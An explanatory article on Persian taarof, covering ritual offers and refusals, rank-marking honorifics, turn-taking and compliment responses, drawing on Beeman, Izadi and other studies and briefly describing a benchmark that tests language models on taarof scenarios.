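# Persian taarof and why conversational AI gets it wrong

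## What is taarof, and who practises it?

Taarof is the Persian system of ritual courtesy, deference and modesty. People who practise it offer things they may not mean to give, refuse things they want, play down praise, and urge others to sit, eat or go through a door first. Iranians do this every day, with shopkeepers and bosses as well as with guests, and foreign visitors often first encounter it when they try to pay for something.

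When a passenger gets ready to pay at the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A visitor might well take this literally, as an offer of a free ride, and answer, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" That answer would be fine in most English-speaking countries. An Iranian passenger recognises the offer as a courtesy and insists on paying: "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay for your service." The driver may refuse the money again, and the passenger offers it again before the driver takes it.

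Both the driver and the passenger gain from this exchange. The driver has generously treated a paying stranger as a guest, and he still gets his money. The passenger has shown that he values the driver's work and would not take advantage of a polite offer. If the passenger says thank you and leaves without paying, the driver must either lose the fare or ask for it, which means admitting that the offer was a formality. Linguists describe such gains and losses in terms of face, the public standing that a person claims and that others can protect, raise or damage. They took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman.

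The words "be my guest" mean the same thing in Tehran as in Toronto, but a passenger should interpret them differently when a taxi driver says them at the end of a ride. This difference is a matter of pragmatics, the study of what people mean by their words in context rather than what the words literally say. Beeman (1986), in *Language, Status, and Power in Iran*, argued that no neat rule ties a Persian expression to a situation, because skilled speakers use their words partly to define the situation. The driver does this in a small way. By saying "guest", he treats the sale as a visit, and the passenger has to answer as a visitor would before the two can return to the fare.

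*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses the taxi ride as its opening example and tests whether language models can handle such exchanges. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chat assistants, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, based on a vast amount of writing. The test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers. It is called TaarofBench and has 450 role-play scenarios. Each prompt (the text the model responds to) sets a scene in Iran, gives the model a part in it and ends with a line from the other person. The reply scores if it is the kind Iranians would expect.

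### The word and its meaning

Taarof is an Arabic word from a root meaning "to know", and in Arabic it means becoming acquainted. According to Beeman's handbook chapter *Ta’ārof*, speakers of some modern Arabic dialects use it to mean dating. *Taarof in Iranian speech etiquette* (Ahmadi Beni, 2022) lists the senses given in Persian dictionaries: getting to know one another, greeting someone, giving a present, inviting someone to a party, and refusing food or an invitation out of embarrassment. The French merchant Jean-Baptiste Tavernier, who travelled in Iran in the seventeenth century, already used the word for courtesy in general, for invitations and for gifts. Some of the gifts were given to powerful men and amounted to bribes.

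The origin of taarof is less clear. Ahmadi Beni reports that some scholars trace it to the period of Arab rule, Beeman to Sufi ritual, and others to the Persian tradition of praise literature. Her own explanation is that Iranians lived for centuries under rulers to whom they could not speak freely, and learned to fit their words to the wishes of the powerful. These accounts are compatible, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide between them. The age of some of the customs is easier to establish. *Etiquette in Persia in the Islamic Period*, an article in Encyclopaedia Iranica, concludes from foreign travellers' descriptions that the ceremonies for paying visits, greeting people and taking leave have had more or less their present form since the Safavid dynasty, which came to power in 1501.

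Later writers most often quote Beeman's definition of taarof as "the active, ritualized realization of differential status in interaction", which he first published in 1976 and which also appears in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof*. In this sense, people use taarof as a ritual to act out who ranks above whom. Iranians use the word more loosely and call both an extravagant offer and its refusal taarof. A guest who hesitates over a plate of sweets will probably hear "please don't do taarof".

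Sahragard (2000), in *Politeness in Persian*, started from this everyday sense. He asked native speakers what taarof is and what it does, using questionnaires, interviews and written scenes with a line left blank for them to fill in, and he came out with five components:

- *adab*, good manners
- *ehteraam*, respect
- *tavaazo*, humility
- *mehmaan-navaazi*, hospitality
- *rudarbaayesti*, roughly the reserve that people feel in front of someone they are not close to

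Respect is plainly about rank, and humility arguably is too, but hospitality and reserve have at least as much to do with how well two people know each other. Beeman's definition therefore seems to fit one large part of taarof better than the whole. It fits the taxi driver poorly, since he is not obviously above or below his passenger.

### Where it turns up

Gohari Sadr and colleagues identified 30 distinct types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural references. Many are variations on offering and declining. When a boss getting himself coffee offers some to an employee, the employee first says no. A neighbour who comes to borrow eggs and is invited in also declines at first. Friends compete to pay for dinner. A shopkeeper tells the customer that the goods cost nothing, and the customer insists on paying. Someone who gives a present calls it a trifle, and the recipient protests that there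 was no need. When a borrower returns something, the owner urges him to keep it longer.

Other types of taarof have little to do with goods. People play down compliments, and if someone praises a thing they own, they may offer to give it away. They offer others their place in a queue, their turn at the door and the better chair. They make requests indirectly. A man whose friend has just agreed to lend him money for a house should still ask whether the friend is sure, to avoid pressuring him. People also soften criticism or keep it to themselves. Goodbyes are long, and a guest may have to insist politely on leaving.

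People can express taarof with gestures instead of words. Ahmadi Beni writes that when Iranians see an acquaintance at a distance, they lay the right palm on the chest and bow slightly. At a doorway, the person giving way puts one hand to the other person's waist and points the way in with the free hand, though a man would not do this to a woman outside his close family.

Much of the talk consists of set phrases, and a listener who took them word by word would get a strange picture. Ghaderi (2025), in *How Ta’ārof works*, lists dozens, with the literal sense of each beside what the speaker conveys by it. A few of them:

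| Occasion | Persian phrase | Literal sense | What the speaker conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a gift or doing a service | *qābele nadāre, māle xodetune* | It is not worthy, it is your own | This is a small thing |
| Inviting someone to dinner | *befarmāyid šām dar xedmat bāšim* | Please command dinner, we are at your service | Do eat with us |
| Welcoming a guest | *manzele xodetun ast* | This is your own home | Make yourself comfortable |
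| Thanking someone for work | *daste šomā dard nakone* | May your hand not hurt | Thank you for your trouble |
| Taking leave | *mozāhem nabāšam* | May I not be a disturbance | I should be going |

English has phrases like these too ("make yourself at home" is close to the third), and English speakers don't take them literally. Persian has many more, and some, like the first, can sound to an outsider exactly like a real offer.

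### When a direct answer is better

Part of knowing taarof is knowing when not to use it. In about 30 per cent of the TaarofBench scenarios, the right response is a direct reply rather than a ritual refusal. In one, an employee brings a traditional drink from her own culture to a meeting and asks the chief executive to try some; turning it down could look disrespectful. In another, a cooking instructor is unsure of a new recipe and asks a student to taste the cake. In a third, a branch manager hands out souvenirs to the honoured guests at a gala dinner.

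The other two cases seem to differ from the boss's coffee in what the person offering stands to lose. The boss loses nothing from an initial refusal. The instructor wants an opinion and doesn't get one, and the employee sees something of her own rejected in front of her colleagues. Gohari Sadr and colleagues do not state this as a rule, and it may not cover every case, but it fits these three.

Refusal can also go on too long. In another scenario, a host has offered chocolate a couple of times, and the guest, who is full, has declined. The host then says, "I won't take no for an answer." Iranians expect the guest to accept a piece out of respect, even if he doesn't intend to eat it. One non-Iranian who tried the scenario answered, "Excuse me? I said no!" Knowing how many refusals are enough is a separate problem.

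People also generally use less taarof the better they know each other. Between close friends or relatives who see what the other needs and simply provide it, heavy courtesy can come across as cold. But this is a fairly loose tendency. More than half of the TaarofBench scenarios have casual settings, and many of those that call for taarof are between friends deciding who buys the popcorn, carries the heavy bag or takes the last seat on the bus. A grandson still offers his grandfather the front seat of the car. As people grow closer, they seem to drop the formal phrases before they stop insisting on paying the bill.

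### Differences among Iranians

Iranians practise taarof whether or not Persian is their first language. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Jews, Zoroastrians and Christians in Iran practise it like everyone else, and Azeri Turks, Kurds and Baluchis do so in their own languages, though those languages may lack Persian's elaborate vocabulary for raising the other person and lowering oneself. Other peoples, such as the Japanese and the Wolof of Senegal, have comparable systems of deference, but in the encyclopaedia's account Iranians stand out for how much they use taarof strategically, to get others to do what they want.

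Within Iran, the best-documented difference is between generations. Pourmohammadi (2018), in *The Use of “Taarof”*, recruited 60 native Persian speakers in parks, shopping malls and similar places in Mashhad and Kerman. The sample was split evenly between men and women, and between people in their twenties and people aged 40 to 59. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then acted out two scenes in pairs, one about buying a watch and one in which somebody praises another person's gardening. Pourmohammadi recorded the scenes and counted the taarof phrases.

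The older speakers used significantly more of them. Of the 30 older participants, 18 agreed that taarof is a mark of good manners, compared with 3 of the 30 younger ones. Nineteen of the younger participants agreed that it makes communication too difficult. But 53 of all 60 participants agreed that taarof is an important part of Iranian culture, and none disagreed. This matches Beeman's remark in Encyclopaedia Iranica that young Iranians complain of taarof in despair even while they practise it.

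The gap in the number of phrases may partly reflect the listener's age rather than the speaker's generation. Pourmohammadi paired young participants with young ones and older with older, so the older speakers were also talking to older people, to whom Iranians owe more courtesy in any case. The attitudes don't have this problem, but as with most research of this kind, a single survey cannot show whether young people are giving up taarof or will grow into it, as their parents perhaps did.

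Responses to compliments suggest real change. *Compliment response patterns between younger and older generations of Persian speakers* (2017) reports how 272 high-school students and teachers responded to four written situations in which somebody compliments them. The students, both boys and girls, overwhelmingly accepted the praise, whereas the older norm is to deflect it. The researchers attribute this partly to changing ideas of politeness. Greetings and farewells have also become shorter among younger and more modern Iranians, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's article on etiquette, perhaps for lack of time.

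The findings on gender are weaker and mixed. Women in Pourmohammadi's sample liked taarof less than men did, with 5 of the 30 women agreeing that it is beautiful, compared with 16 of the 30 men. Across all the recordings, men and women used about the same amount of taarof and differed on only three phrases. However, Makarova and Pourmohammadi's article on gender reports that women used fewer taarof expressions than men in the shopping dialogues. The older literature on women's speech would predict the opposite, since it tends to describe women as more polite than men. The listener's gender may also matter. Gohari Sadr and colleagues cite a 2023 doctoral thesis by Shiri for the finding that Iranians may use more taarof when they speak *to* women.

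Some of Pourmohammadi's numbers deserve caution. The text of the thesis reports no significant age difference in how often people say they use taarof, but the figures beside it show one. The thesis also treats the gender difference on that question as significant, although its p-value is 0.07 and the usual cut-off is 0.05. A p-value of 0.07 means that a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if men and women did not really differ. With 60 volunteers and dozens of comparisons, a few spurious differences are likely. The gap between the generations over good manners, with a p-value of 0.0001, is unlikely to be due to chance.

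The survey suggests that even people who grew up with taarof often find it hard to apply. All 60 respondents lived in Iran and spoke only Persian, but only 18 said they knew well when to use taarof and when not to; another 33 said "somewhat". Forty-four felt pressure to use it at least sometimes. More respondents reported at least occasional trouble with other Iranians because they *had* used taarof (41) than because they had not (31).

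### Taarof abroad

Iranians who emigrate continue to practise taarof. Pourmohammadi reprints a scene from a 2015 *Los Angeles Times* report on an ice-cream parlour in Westwood, a part of Los Angeles with many Iranian businesses. Two middle-aged men came to the till with an $18 bill. One handed over his credit card; his friend got him in something close to a chokehold, snatched the card back and held out his own. They crashed into the table under the cash register and broke one of its legs. The owner said this happened every Saturday.

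Not all emigrants are so attached to it. Haghighat (2016), in *Socio-Cultural Attitudes to Ta'arof among Iranian Immigrants in Canada*, surveyed 60 first-generation immigrants in Saskatoon and compared long-settled immigrants with more recent arrivals. The long-settled group used taarof less, with both Iranians and non-Iranians, and viewed it significantly more negatively. Participants generally disliked the pressure taarof put on them and did not want to teach it to their children. Some still used it occasionally with Canadians of other backgrounds, who presumably took it at face value.

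Life in Canada may gradually erode taarof among immigrants, but Haghighat's study cannot establish this. It compared long-settled immigrants with newcomers at one moment rather than following the same people over the years, so the two groups may have differed before they left Iran. Emigration also does not fully explain the dislike of taarof. Pourmohammadi based her questionnaire on Haghighat's, and her participants, who had stayed in Iran, complained of the same pressure. Emigrants may simply be living where they can act on a complaint they brought from home.

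Their children form another group, which linguists call heritage speakers. They learned Persian at home while growing up in a society that speaks another language. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 of their scenarios to 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 people with no Iranian background. In the scenarios that called for taarof, the heritage speakers' results fell between those of the other two groups. This suggests that a person can speak Persian with their parents and still miss taarof, for example by taking a taxi driver's offer of a free ride literally.

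## How does rank decide who speaks, sits and goes first?

In Iran, the person of higher rank normally goes through a door first, takes the best seat and speaks first, but seldom without some discussion. The junior person offers the first turn or the best seat, the senior may offer it back, and two people of about the same rank can keep offering it to each other for quite a while.

Beeman's *Language, Status, and Power in Iran* is still the fullest account of how this works. He spent a year in a village called Gavaki and also dealt with offices in Shiraz and Tehran, much of it while the shah was in power. Some of the landlords and courtiers in his examples are gone, but researchers who record Iranians today still start from his description.

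### Tribute, favours and honours

Beeman begins with what people do for one another. They hand over goods, they do things, and they get the other person to give or do something. Between unequals, each of these has a different name depending on its direction:

| | Junior to senior | Senior to junior |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | tribute | reward |
| Actions | service | favour |
| Getting the other to act | petition | order |

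A clerk who drives his director home is doing a service, but the same drive is called a favour when the director does it for the clerk. The name matters because it comes with duties. A senior person ought to be generous, and a junior one ought to show gratitude, obedience and respect.

At the Iranian New Year, one office worker gave the tea-servers and errand runners very large tips. The next day a tea-server asked him to find a job for his brother. The man had tipped as a patron would, so the tea-server treated him as one. Another man, who was making no progress with an official, pleaded and broke down in tears, and the official immediately gave him what he wanted. Beeman interprets the weeping as a petition so abject that the official more or less had to respond with a favour.

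Iranians call the senior person *bozorgtar*, "bigger", or *bālātar*, "higher". This kind of rank is relative, so even the lowest street sweeper outranks younger street sweepers. It can also change quickly. When one young man came home with a degree from the United States, his father and uncles tried to kiss his feet. This disconcerted him so much that he could not stay in the village for long.

Senior people sit at the head of the room and stay there while junior people move around. At a village wedding, the headman, the schoolteachers and the large landowners kept their seats as the bridegroom and his father brought them tea, cigarettes and food. Villagers also used to give the landlord's agent a place at the head of the room, or a separate room. They stopped after land reform, and he stopped coming to weddings outside his immediate family.

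Equals neither offer tribute nor grant favours, so they press honours on each other. Beeman's best example comes from Laurence Loeb, who studied a synagogue in Shiraz in the 1960s. On high holidays everyone left the honour of leading prayers to the chief prayer leader, but at other times any literate member could press it on any other. A member gained credit by offering it to someone of higher rank who accepted, bestowing it on someone of lower rank, or pressing it on a near equal. He also gained credit by accepting it himself after much protest.

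A man in the congregation could not accept the honour from someone far above him, because the offer would suggest that the great man was mocking him. He could accept it from someone below him as his due. In Beeman's view, an offer from an equal was the safest to accept, since it left neither man obliged to the other. A man moved up in the congregation when members of a slightly higher group began to press the honour on him as if he were already one of them.

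Beeman also writes that people do not practise taarof with intimates, who can simply tell each other to sit down or hand something over. But friends do fight over the bill, so the claim applies mainly to the language of rank.

### Gaining by giving way

Deferring is nearly always the safer choice. If the other person is senior, the one who defers has behaved correctly. If the other person is junior, the one who defers has been gracious, and the junior looks rude if he accepts. Beeman calls this "getting the lower hand". Deferring has further uses when rank is unclear. A powerful man can avoid petitioners by not noticing them, but once he is talking to someone who treats him as a superior, he is under pressure to be generous, while little is expected of the person who deferred.

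A villager in Gavaki explained how he got things out of a wealthy landowner, Hajji Mohammed. He greeted him with full ceremony, told him he was greater than all the villagers and that they could not live without him, and then made his request. The Persian name for this is *xar kardan*, "making a donkey" of someone.

Beeman once needed information from an office in Tehran and doubted that he would get it. A friend went in ahead to announce him, speaking respectfully to the official, far more respectfully about Beeman, and very humbly about himself. The friend and the official were about equal in rank, and Beeman was well below both. During the visit, though, Beeman was treated as the highest in rank, the official as second and the friend as lowest, and Beeman got his information without delay.

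Iranians who heard Beeman talk about such manoeuvres objected that he had left out how pleasant, even exhilarating, it is to behave respectfully towards someone one really respects. Beeman offers some support for this: in a word-association test with Iranians, "to give respect" was most closely associated with "to like, to love". The landowner was still tricked, but that sort of flattery could hardly work if nobody ever used the same words sincerely.

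### Through the doorway

The main word Iranians use at a door is *befarmāyid*, the polite imperative of *farmudan*, "to command", a verb people don't use for their own commands. Dictionaries often translate *befarmāyid* as "please", but it literally tells the other person to command. Iranians also use it to offer a chair, a glass of tea or a turn to speak, usually with a gesture to show which. It lets a speaker get a superior to move without giving him an order.

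When a head of department and a junior clerk reach a door together, the clerk stops and says *befarmāyid*. On Beeman's account this is tribute, although no goods change hands, and the head can simply walk through. If the head speaks first, he is granting a favour, and the clerk should not accept it at once. The clerk returns the offer by answering *xāheš mikonam*, "I beg you", and the head goes first after all. The head has been gracious and the clerk modest, and they go through in the same order as they would have anyway.

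When two colleagues of the same grade reach a doorway, neither owes the other precedence, so each presses the other to go first. Giving in is respectable, because it means accepting an honour from an equal after protesting, and staying behind is courteous. The person who goes first has still let the other place him higher, at least for that encounter.

The order of entry is simpler at a host's own front door, because the host ushers the guest in. Rank is less simple, because the visitor has already lowered himself by coming and by greeting first, and becoming a guest raises him again. In a public place, where neither person is the host, two people may compete for the role, each trying to usher the other along.

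A junior person can also avoid the contest. Beeman describes servants and low-grade office workers who keep several paces behind a superior, even when the two have just been talking, so that they never have to settle who goes through a door first. A hostess carrying round a tray of sweets has her hands full, so nobody can press one on her. The strongest move is to fold one's hands and look at the floor, because the other person cannot argue with that and has to go first, sometimes in real irritation.

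### Rank in the grammar

Two people at a doorway cannot both go first or both go last, but in speech both can take the lower position. Persian speakers use one set of words for their own actions, placing themselves below their ordinary standing (self-lowering), and another for the listener's actions, placing the listener above his or her ordinary standing (other-raising). Both people can use both sets at once without contradicting each other.

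The table gives some common forms from *Language, Status, and Power in Iran*, with two set phrases from Ghaderi's list in the last row. In these spellings, *x* sounds like the *ch* in "loch", *š* like *sh*, and *č* like the *ch* in "church".

| Ordinary form | Self-lowering, with literal sense | Other-raising, with literal sense |
|---|---|---|
| *man* (I), *šomā* (you) | *bande*, slave; *čāker*, servant | *jenāb-e āli*, excellency |
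| *goftan*, to say | *arz kardan*, to petition | *farmudan*, to command |
| *dādan*, to give | *taqdim kardan*, to offer | *lotf kardan*, to do a favour |
| *āmadan*, to come | *xedmat rasidan*, to arrive in service | *tašrif āvardan*, to bring one's presence |
| *raftan*, to go | *xedmat rasidan*, to arrive in service | *tašrif bordan*, to take one's presence |
| (set phrases) | *mā xāke pāye šomā hastim*, we are the dust of your feet | *šomā tāje sar-e mā hastid*, you are the crown on our head |

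Encyclopaedia Iranica reverses the two labels for "give" that appear in Beeman's book. Beeman's arrangement fits the literal senses better, because when I give, I make you an offering, and when you give, you do me a favour.

The verbs for "say" exactly match the petitions and orders of Beeman's model. Someone who doesn't catch a remark can ask *če farmudid?*, literally "What did you command?" The speaker then repeats it, beginning *arz kardam ke*, "I petitioned that". Beeman insists that a translator should write only "What did you say?" and "I said that". The listener notices the courtesy but doesn't take the remark as an actual petition.

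Speakers can make many other verbs respectful by replacing the ordinary *kardan*, "to do", with *farmudan*. This works only for deliberate actions. A popular television comedy got a laugh by having a villager break this rule. To be polite to a widow from the city, the villager used *farmudan* when asking how many years ago her husband had died, roughly as if the man had commanded his own death.

The more respectful a Persian verb of movement is, the less it specifies about the movement. A speaker can use the same expression for a very important person's going, coming or being somewhere, because the honour of that person's presence matters more than how they got there. The most elevated of these expressions literally means "to command another's head to be raised".

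Persian also uses the plural for one respected person. *Šomā*, the plural "you", is the safe choice for a stranger, and *to* is the singular. Neither word shows rank by itself. Two friends may both say *to*, but an employer who says *to* and gets *šomā* back stands higher. In the third person, "he ate" is *u xord*, but for someone respected it is *išān xordand*, literally "they ate". This choice also depends on who is listening. Under Beeman's rules, a clerk who mentions his supervisor to the director would use the plain *u*, even though the supervisor outranks him, because the director outranks them both.

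Speakers also often call themselves "we". This presents the speaker as part of a group without lowering his status, which may be why educated people prefer it to "slave". One man told Beeman that saying "we" made him seem to speak for many people. He explained, "If I flatter a man personally he will assume I want a favor."

Equals can switch this deference on and off within a minute. At a committee meeting described in Beeman's notes, a provincial governor spoke of what they could do "with the help of his excellency Dr. Safa'i", the university chancellor, who was sitting next to him. He asked whether it was possible for the honourable doctor to order that "they" send a certain report by the day after tomorrow. Then he turned aside and said, in the familiar singular, "You have it; it's ready, isn't it?" It wasn't, and the chancellor, also using the singular, said he would telephone the next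 day.

### Honorifics between friends, and too many of them

Friends keep using some of the humblest phrases even when they drop the others. *Iranian Ritual Politeness System* (Izadi, 2020) analyses a conversation, from everyday talk that Izadi recorded between 2010 and 2013, in which two close friends say goodnight at a front door. One says "we are at your service", and the other answers *čākeretam*, "I'm your slave". The *-et* in the middle is the singular "your", which nobody would use to a superior. Ghaderi also lists the phrase as informal and friendly. A translator who saw only the word "slave" would badly misread the relationship.

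Izadi explains such courtesies more in terms of closeness than Beeman does. Summing up his 2015 article *Persian honorifics and im/politeness as social practice* and later work, Izadi argues that Iranians maintain their connection with others through hospitality, by always being ready to receive the other person as a guest and put that person's needs before their own. But some distance has to remain between two people for taarof to have any place. The example of the two friends at the door supports his explanation, because both call themselves servants even though neither needs to settle who ranks higher.

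Overly polite language can also convey anger or sarcasm, though an outsider who heard only the words would take it for respect. Beeman noticed that Iranians who are offended in public often grow gradually more polite, so that nobody can accuse them of an insult. Among students he surveyed at Pahlavi University in Shiraz, someone who normally called a parent *to* could switch to *šomā* as sarcasm, and an honorific addressed to a servant signalled cold anger.

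*Over-politeness in Persian professional interactions* (Izadi, 2016) examines excessive politeness in two kinds of academic talk among Iranians. It uses conversation analysis, which follows a conversation turn by turn to see how each speaker takes what the last one said. Conduct became over-polite when the participants themselves treated it as too polite, though the same sort of conduct usually passes as polite. If that is right, no list of phrases could mark the point where courtesy becomes excessive. A listener has to know what the speaker owes the other person, and usually how the speaker has talked to them recently.

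Ghaderi studied natural conversations in families, workplaces and public transactions, and his view of hierarchy overlaps with Beeman's. He divides taarof into address terms that reflect hierarchy, self-lowering expressions, and ritual exchanges such as repeatedly refusing a gift. The address terms include both "your excellency" and warm ones like *bābā*, "Dad", so a single system covers rank and closeness. He calls the usual pattern "asymmetric reciprocity", in which both people give but hierarchy makes what they give unequal. The clerk's deference and the director's graciousness at the door would be an example. Ghaderi also finds that people adapt or subvert the forms as power shifts between them. His analysis is qualitative, so it can show that these patterns exist in present-day Persian but not how often Iranians follow them.

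Some of the forms have changed since Beeman's fieldwork. Nanbakhsh (2012), in *Politeness and address forms in contemporary Persian*, describes how the ideology of the 1979 revolution brought "brother" and "sister" into wide public use. These words seem to treat everyone as equals. But the honorifics that Izadi recorded three decades later, and those that Ghaderi lists, come largely from the older system.

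### Who speaks first

The junior person should greet first, and the senior person should open the conversation. Beeman treats these as two halves of one principle, in which the junior acknowledges the senior by greeting, and the senior agrees to deal with him by going on to talk. If the senior person greets first, a quick-witted junior may reply *arz kardam, salām*, literally "I petitioned: hello". The past tense implies that he had already said it, or at least meant to.

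Beyond the greeting, a junior who brings up matters of his own risks being called *por-ru* (brash). Children learn this as they approach puberty. Small children can interrupt adults fairly freely, but older ones must not take the initiative with people of higher standing. In the notes to *Language, Status, and Power in Iran*, Beeman remarks that forwardness can be effective in formal company if the speaker observes all the proper courtesies, but is rude without them.

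At a doctoral defence in Tehran, for example, the two examiners might be a senior professor and an assistant professor. When the chair asks for the first question, the assistant professor says nothing and looks towards her colleague. He turns to her and says *befarmāyid*, offering her the turn much as he might invite her to go through a door first. She answers *xāheš mikonam* and invites him to begin instead.

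He could now start without seeming odd. But suppose he repeats the invitation and says he would like to hear her questions first. Refusing again would mean overruling him, so she begins with *bā ejāze-ye tān*, "with your permission", and then *arz konam ke*, roughly "let me petition that". These phrases place her below him even as she speaks first. Beeman found that speakers use such phrases both to get attention and to restate their relative rank before they come to the point. Friends in a relaxed setting can simply say *migam*, "I say".

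The scene is invented, but Beeman recorded the phrases. She was right to stay silent until the professor spoke to her, but *befarmāyid* calls for a response, so she then had to accept the invitation or politely decline it. Both examiners also benefit in practice if she goes first, because he hears what she thinks before his own opinion makes it awkward for her to disagree.

Real defences have an agenda that limits this kind of courtesy. They centre on a series of criticisms and replies, and Izadi (2017), in *Turn-Taking, Preference, and Face in Criticism Responses*, studied how participants in Iranian defences allot the turns. Rank can still interfere. Izadi (2023), in *On the moral grounds of professional argumentative talk*, reports a defence in which a co-supervisor sided against his fellow supervisor, retorted to an examiner and pulled rank over him. In another, an examiner kept intervening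 to defend the candidate against his fellow examiner. Izadi calls both cases anomalous, and the participants were speaking English, which lacks most of the Persian honorifics. Still, the cases show that academics who know the rules of deference don't always follow them.

A junior person can be too polite by speaking at all. Beeman was sitting in the provincial governor's office in Shiraz when a tea-server came round and had one glass left over. A minor official motioned the server towards a villager standing in the corner by the door. The villager began a flattering protest to the official, who lost his temper. He asked the villager whether he was doing taarof over a glass of tea and who he thought he was, then told him to drink it. According to Beeman, the villager should have waved the server away and looked in the other direction without a word. By protesting, he had acted like a guest,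 which a man standing in the corner was not. He also had business with the official, which made his compliments look suspicious.

Some Iranians believe that villagers and poorer people do not know how to practise taarof, partly because a person who feels too low to claim any relationship with a visitor may answer a direct question in two or three words, with no courtesies. Elaborate courtesies would imply that such a relationship existed. Beeman points out that the same people are not shy in settings where everyone knows each other's standing. Between close friends, however, refusing to speak is a way to show offence. This is called *qahr*, and relatives and friends will press the two to make up.

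In a family discussion, silence can be harder to interpret. Suppose three generations are talking about whether to sell the grandfather's orchard. His seventeen-year-old grandson thinks the price is too low, but he pours the tea and says nothing while his uncles speak. When the grandfather asks him directly what he thinks, staying silent would seem sullen, so he might say *har čišomā amr konid*, "whatever you command", a phrase on Ghaderi's list. This is a polite answer that gives no opinion. If the grandfather wants to know more, he will probably have to ask again, perhaps about the price in particular. Until then, the family can't infer from the boy's silence or his polite answer that he agrees with the sale.

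How much a teenager holds back probably depends a good deal on the household. In Beeman's survey at Pahlavi University, about half the students called their mothers *to* and about half *šomā*, and he found no fully predictable pattern. But when other people were there, especially older relatives, the students always used *šomā* or something more respectful.

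## How do Persian speakers answer a compliment?

Agreeing with a compliment sounds like boasting, and disagreeing contradicts someone who is being kind. Pomerantz described this problem among American speakers in 1978, and Persian speakers face it too. They learn a large stock of ready-made answers early. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville (2012), in *A contrastive study of compliment responses among Persians and Australians*, describe how a parent prompts a silent child, sometimes imitating the child's intonation: "say 'thank you Auntie! Your eyes see everything as beautiful!'"

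### The usual answers

The most obvious way to be modest is to deny the merit. A cook whose guests praise the dinner may say she doesn't think the food is well cooked. A more general denial is *qābel nistim*, "we are not worthy", in which "we" can mean just the speaker, as it often does in Persian. The phrase conveys something like "you're too generous about me". Denial avoids self-praise but contradicts the guest.

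Speakers can avoid that problem by crediting a parent, a teacher, God or luck without disputing the praise. A compliment to one person can then add to the *āberu* of several (roughly, their credit or prestige in the eyes of others). For example, a daughter praised for her exam results adds to her parents' *āberu* when she thanks them.

A speaker can also return the compliment to the person who gave it. Parents teach their children to say *češmātun qašang mibine*, literally "your eyes see it as beautiful", which suggests that the thing may be ordinary and that the other person sees it generously. One speaker answered praise for a new house by saying that the presence of friends made it much more beautiful.

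Persian speakers also have set phrases that simply give thanks. *Lotf dārid*, "you have kindness", acknowledges the other person's goodwill and leaves open whether the praise is true. *Qorbān-e šomā*, which Encyclopaedia Iranica translates as "your self-sacrificer", is warmer and isn't meant literally. Iranica describes it as a routine way to take leave or close a letter. *Self-sacrifice expressions in Persian* lists answering a compliment among the uses of such phrases, along with saying goodbye and politely turning down an invitation.

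When the compliment is about a possession, the owner may offer to give it away. The usual phrase is *qābele nadāre* (often spelled *ghabel nadare*), "it is not worthy of you", which people also say when giving a present. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville begin their article with an invented scene in which a non-Persian says "What a nice bag!" The Persian owner answers that the bag is unworthy of someone so great and urges her to take it. The other woman is taken aback, thanks her and keeps the bag. The owner meant the offer as a courtesy, but the woman who accepted it may have done so only because refusing a present seemed rude.

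Herbert, an American researcher whose list of reply types many later studies use, classed such offers as responses to a request. In his view, the owner takes the compliment as a hint that the other person wants the thing. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville think Persian speakers make the offer because taarof calls for it, whether or not they suspect a hint. This seems right, since people use the same phrase for presents that nobody has asked for or admired.

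### Shekasteh-nafsi

Most of these answers reflect the Persian ideal of *shekasteh-nafsi*, literally "broken self". Sharifian (2008), in *Cultural schemas in L1 and L2 compliment responses*, translates it as "modesty" and calls it a cultural schema, a shared pattern of expectations that guides what people say. It leads speakers to reject or scale down praise, play down their talents and achievements, and give the credit to the other person, a relative, a friend or God. He thinks it is rooted in the spiritual traditions of Iranian society.

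Shekasteh-nafsi, or Persian modesty, doesn't imply low self-regard. A cook may deny that her food is good while thinking it is the best meal she has made all year, and she assumes that her guests won't take the denial as a serious judgement. Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville say that most Persians in Iran will disagree with compliments insincerely, to avoid praising themselves, whereas Anglo-Australians seemed to disagree mostly when they meant it.

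Researchers can't tell from a written reply what its writer believes, so that contrast rests partly on their judgement. There is better evidence that modest answers are a matter of manners. Parents teach the formulas to children who are too young to have much of an opinion of their own merits. Some Persians living in Australia wrote on their questionnaires that disagreeing with a compliment was very Persian, and that they avoided it to sound more like native English speakers. If they had disagreed because they thought poorly of themselves, the habit would have been much harder to drop when they changed languages.

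### An exam result

In the first scenario of Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville's questionnaire, someone who has passed the university entrance examination runs into a former teacher, who is delighted and says, "You did a great job." A student in Tehran might answer, "Thank you, you're very kind. I owe it to your teaching." An Anglo-Australian student might say, "Thanks! I worked really hard for it, so I'm thrilled."

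Both answers are invented, but they fit what the participants wrote. None of the Persians in Iran agreed with praise for an achievement when it came from a teacher or their mother. The Anglo-Australians seemed much more comfortable accepting a teacher's praise.

Both students say thank you and then explain their success. The Australian mentions her own work, which is true and which her teacher will probably be glad to hear. The Iranian credits her teacher, which is presumably also partly true. The teacher can then protest that she did the work herself. If he does, he recognizes her effort without her having to mention it, and she has thanked him for his part.

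An Australian teacher hearing the Iranian student's answer might find it charming, or might worry that she lacked confidence. An Iranian teacher hearing the Australian student's answer could feel that the student had forgotten him. But the Iranian student could have agreed if a friend had congratulated her, since the Persians in Iran did accept praise for their achievements from friends.

### Counting the replies

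Motaghi-Tabari and de Beuzeville modelled their study on one Sharifian published in 2005. He gave Iranians and Anglo-Australians a discourse completion test, a written questionnaire that describes a situation and asks participants what they would say. The Iranians answered in Persian and the Australians in English. The Iranians' answers largely fitted the ideal of shekasteh-nafsi. The Australians' did not reflect a similar ideal, although to some extent they too played down what was praised.

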